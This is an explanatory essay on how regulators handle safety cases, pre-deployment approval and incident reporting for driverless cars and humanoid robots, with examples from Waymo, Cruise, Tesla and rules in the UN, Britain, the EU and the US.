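Using more alarms does not necessarily reduce injuries. In a randomised trial in 16 hospital nursing units, Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) gave half the units training and support to make more use of bed alarms, which sound when a patient starts to get up. Alarm use rose sharply, but falls and injuries did not decrease significantly. A nurse may not arrive in time to prevent a fall. Fall detectors have a more achievable purpose, to shorten the wait for help after a fall, and trials should measure that wait.

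There is better evidence for removing useless alarms. In 2014 Boston Medical Center reported that changing the settings on its heart monitors had cut audible alarms on one unit by 89%. The hospital eliminated many alarms that reset themselves before anyone acted on them. This is harder to do with a gun detector, because raising its threshold might also make it miss a real gun.

Regular practice with known examples seems to help human reviewers. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of images with many targets, along with feedback, reduced misses when volunteers returned to images with few. Airports already insert fake weapons into the X-ray images their screeners check. A gun-detection company could do the same with its reviewers, as long as the test images could never reach a school or the police.

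Nobody appears to have tested safeguards against the failure at Kenwood, where people had already identified the alarm as false. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. It also wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This check matters most because a police officer called the precinct by a separate route, so a dispatcher who did not ask where the report came from would have had no reason to look for a cancellation.

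## What regulators require before deployment and after an incident

For driverless cars, the European Union, Britain and the United Nations lean towards making companies prove that a vehicle is safe before it goes on public roads. The US government relies mainly on investigating after something goes wrong, although some states, including California, require permits.

### How a safety case works

The usual proof is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company starts with a broad claim, divides it into smaller ones that it can test, and gives the evidence for each. A good safety case also lists what could prove it wrong.

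Take the claim that a robotaxi yields to pedestrians at night. It is too vague to test, so the company might narrow it: on streets with a limit of 30 mph or less, the car fails to yield no more than once in a million night-time crossings. Here is a simplified argument for that claim, with invented figures:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The main software detects pedestrians at least 40 metres away | 3,000 night-time test crossings without a miss | Nobody in the tests wore reflective strips |
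| The car can stop in time after detecting someone | It stopped within 20 metres from 30 mph on a track | The track was dry and the tyres were new |
| A separate braking system catches the main software's misses | 3,000 more crossings without a miss, with the main software off | Both systems may miss the same people |
| The car slows down when dirt or glare impairs its sensors | Tests with mud, spray and headlights | Fog was not in the tests |

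By the rule of three, 3,000 crossings without a miss show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If both systems are that good and fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million crossings, as the company claims.

But suppose that one in 20 of the main software's misses involves something that also causes the backup to miss the person, such as reflective strips. The combined rate is then one in 20,000. If people cross in front of the company's cars 20,000 times a night, the fleet will fail to yield about once a night instead of once every 50 nights. A sceptical assessor would require the company to test reflective clothing.

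Testing the whole claim directly would take 3 million crossings without a failure, or 150 nights of driving by that fleet. A company can't do this before it has a fleet, so at first it has to rely partly on argument, which it then checks against real driving.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it and can choose favourable tests. Its reliability depends largely on whether an independent reviewer reads it and knows enough to find the gaps.

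### Hazards from a system that works as designed

Traditional safety engineering for cars, as in the ISO 26262 standard, deals mainly with faults such as a broken sensor or a short circuit. Uber's car in Tempe had no such fault, but its software was following bad rules.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, or when someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that make the system behave dangerously. They can redesign the system to handle a known condition, or exclude that condition from the operational design domain. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

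Engineers can estimate how often they will meet a new condition, even though nobody can list the unknown ones. A method from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good bases the estimate on the number of things seen exactly once. Suppose engineers sort 5,000 dangerous events from test driving by cause, and 50 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next event has a cause they have never seen is about 50/5,000, or 1%. The estimate holds only while the cars keep driving in similar conditions, so a company that expands to a new city has to start again.

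UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless machine should cover. Koopman, whose criticisms of Cruise and Waymo appear in earlier sections, led work on its first draft. The standard has long lists of topics that the company must address or explain why it can leave out, including unusual road users, maintenance and behaviour after a crash. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests, but it requires an independent assessment and measurements after launch to check whether the claims in the safety case are still true.

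Working through such a list should prompt a company to ask what its car would do with a person underneath it. Cruise evidently had not asked this. But the standard is voluntary, and a company can follow it without publishing its safety case.

### United Nations, British and European rules

The UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must also record safety data and keep reporting on the system's performance after launch.

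The rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and later reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report. This approach suits a technology that can fail in many unexpected ways, but two national authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

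The forum adopted two versions because its members belong to different treaties. One version is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain and the EU members. The other is for members of a separate treaty, including the United States and China. Those countries must each still decide whether to write it into their own law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a similar standard, that of a "careful and competent" human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, and makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information. Under such a law, Cruise's staff would have risked much more by not mentioning that their car had dragged a woman.

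The EU regulates robots mainly through its Machinery Regulation. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but an independent body must assess any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers train most person detectors once and then leave them unchanged, and it is unclear whether the requirement covers these. If it doesn't, the manufacturer of a robot arm with learned vision may be able to avoid the independent check.

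The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under certain other EU laws. The provider must then manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Cars are largely exempt from these duties because the EU intends to put similar requirements into its vehicle rules.

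| Rules | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 20 May 2024; the government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, safety components of products | Original date 2 August 2027; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028 |

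Global Issues reported in June that the UN rules would take effect in about a month. For the version that Britain and the EU use, early 2027 is more likely, because its treaty gives countries six months to object.

### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that new models meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it can investigate them afterwards.

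On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that the car met every applicable federal safety standard. The agency opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

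*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one of the agency's 21 requests concerns a standard under which the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Others concern mirrors and whether Tesla certified the Cybercab with temporary controls. Tesla had to answer under oath by 30 October. Its public reply read, in full, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

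Zoox tried the same approach in 2022 with a robotaxi that also has no manual controls. NHTSA investigated, and after about two years of stalemate Zoox agreed to ask for an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox received one in summer 2026, but the law limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, Tesla will have no such limit, and other companies will have less reason to ask for exemptions.

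The inquiry is about whether the Cybercab is legal, and its outcome will reveal little about whether the car can detect a pedestrian. The federal standards date from when every car had a human driver, so they cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors and include no general test of driving software. FMVSS 127 will test one part of that software, automatic braking, but not before 2029.

NHTSA is working on broader tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify and measure "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants objective tests, so that a manufacturer knows for certain whether its car passes. But a manufacturer can tune its software to pass a published test, so such tests would work best alongside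 a safety case that covers the situations they leave out.

### Safety assessments that stayed voluntary

After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require every company testing driverless cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. It also recommended that NHTSA check whether each company had adequate safeguards, including a way to monitor its operators. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

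NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the idea once there was more agreement.

The lack of an agreed evaluation method in 2020 was a real problem but a weak reason not to collect the assessments. NHTSA could have learned how to evaluate them by reading them, and it could have seen without an industry consensus that a company had no plan for monitoring its operators. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says the voluntary reports have "very limited benefit" because many lack meaningful technical information and NHTSA does not evaluate them. The page still lists both recommendations and does not mark them closed, although it marks others that way.

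A House panel voted 12 to 11 in February 2026 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on safety cases, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to the government. His objection is strong, since a safety case is not much of a check if no outsider reads it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

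### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the driver took over just before impact.

| Deadline | Driverless-car crashes that companies must report |
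|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, or with less if the car was the only vehicle involved or hit something |

Companies must report any crash in which a driverless car hits a pedestrian, even if the person is unhurt. Only the five-day rule applies to driver-assistance systems, and for them a vehicle being towed does not by itself trigger a report. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

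The order can work quickly. Five days after its car hit the girl in Santa Monica, Waymo submitted its report, and NHTSA opened an investigation that same day.

The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June that year, replaced one-day deadlines with five-day ones, added the $1,000 threshold and ended the monthly reports from companies with no crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes only minor damage. This removes from the reports many crashes in which the driverless car was standing still, but also some minor rear-end collisions that could have revealed a car braking for pedestrians who weren't there.

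NHTSA publishes the reports every month but removes personal information and anything a company claims is confidential. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items, but these are among the most useful to an outsider: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without the written account, a researcher may know that a car hit a pedestrian at 15 mph but not whether the person was crossing, lying in the road or getting out of a parked car.

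In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expected about 5,425 driverless-car crash reports a year and rejected requests to add near misses, total mileage and independent verification. It described its reporting order as an early warning system, not a way to compare companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. More reporting would take companies time, but reporting total mileage would take very little because they already record it. Without it, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

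Near misses would be harder to define and collect data on. But because the order leaves them out, it did not require Waymo to report that its cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin and Atlanta without hitting anyone.

The system also depends on companies reporting honestly and on time. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports. By September 2025, NHTSA was investigating numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

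### Who must report an injury by a robot

The crash-reporting order covers only vehicles made mainly for public roads, so it does not apply to a humanoid robot in a kitchen or at a kung fu show. No equivalent order for humanoids appears to exist anywhere.

If a robot kills a worker in the United States, the employer must tell the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, within eight hours of the death. The employer has 24 hours to report a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. This duty covers only employees, so the employer does not have to tell OSHA if the same robot kicks a member of the public, such as a child in an audience.

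The manufacturer of a home robot must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours if it has information suggesting that the robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. An injury alone does not require a report, and a company that blames the owner or a remote operator may conclude that the robot has no defect. The law also restricts what the commission can publish from these reports.

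The CPSC separately estimates product injuries from the records of about 100 of the country's roughly 5,000 hospital emergency departments. If humanoid robots sent 500 people to hospital in a year, the sample would include about ten of those people. Researchers would find those ten only if staff had recorded that a robot was involved.

Other places have broader reporting duties. Since December 2024, EU law has required manufacturers to report accidents in which a consumer product kills someone or seriously harms their health. In Britain, a business must report an accident connected with its work if a member of the public goes from the scene to hospital for treatment. That should cover a spectator who goes to hospital from a robot show, but not a child whose parents take them to a doctor the next day.

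Most of the known injuries at public shows happened in China. The country's 2020 rules on consumer-product recalls require businesses to report products that have caused, or could cause, death or serious injury. But a robot that a contractor operates in a museum is probably not a consumer product. The family in Xiangyang could not get an investigation report about their daughter.

Because of these gaps, press reports are the main evidence of how often humanoids hurt people in public, and they are poor evidence. Five of the cases in the earlier section on humanoids involved an injury to a spectator between November 2025 and June 2026. The available evidence is consistent with those being the only such injuries worldwide, or about one every six weeks. It is also consistent with journalists having heard of only one in 20, which would mean about 100 injuries, or roughly three a week.

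A modest reporting order for public and household robots could require manufacturers and operators to report any injury that needed medical treatment, state whether a person was controlling the robot, and publish how many hours their robots ran. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes a company about two hours, which is a small burden when a robot has hurt someone.

### The case for lighter rules

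The best argument for lighter rules is that delaying deployment can lead to deaths. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars drives roughly 208 million miles a year if each car covers 1,000 miles a week. At the injury rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would injure about 71 pedestrians over that distance and Waymo's cars about 5. A rule that kept the fleet off the road for a year would therefore lead to about 66 more pedestrian injuries.

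This is probably too high, because a robotaxi without a passenger doesn't replace anyone's journey. If half of its miles are empty and human drivers would have covered only the other half, the human total falls to about 36 injuries and the number prevented to about 30. That is still a considerable benefit, but it depends on Waymo's record, and a regulator can't assume that a new company's cars would prevent any injuries.

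*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) argues that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is an industry that profits when people get hurt. Lawyers have a financial interest in lawsuits and companies have one in avoiding them, but neither interest determines whether a rule is useful. Where nobody checks a car before it goes on the road, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few incentives for a careless company to take precautions.

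Standards can also keep manufacturers from changing their designs. The rule that brakes need a foot control made sense when every car had a driver, but it doesn't make a driverless car safer. Morrison wants to keep the requirements for how well such a car brakes and drop those that dictate its design. This is sensible because it would let designs change while still regulating the cars.

### The case for stricter rules

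When regulators rely on investigating after harm, the public, including pedestrians who never chose to take part, in effect tests the systems for faults. One software update can give a whole fleet the same fault, as happened before the school bus recall, so many people may be at risk before a regulator has seen enough incidents to act.

To act after an incident, a regulator must also be able to find out what happened and stop the cars. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. It could do this because the state required a permit. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. A single set of rules would be easier for companies to follow, but if it removed state permits without adding a federal one, no US regulator would have to approve a driverless car before it carried passengers.

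Strict rules need not cause long delays. A regulator could let a company start with 50 cars based on a safety case, and allow more as their driving record grows. If each car drove 1,000 miles a week, the first 50 would cover 2.6 million miles in a year. Average human drivers would injure about one pedestrian over that distance, so injury counts would be almost no use for judging whether the cars were safer. The regulator would have to rely on more frequent events, such as hard braking near pedestrians and illegal passes of school buses, which the federal order does not require companies to report.
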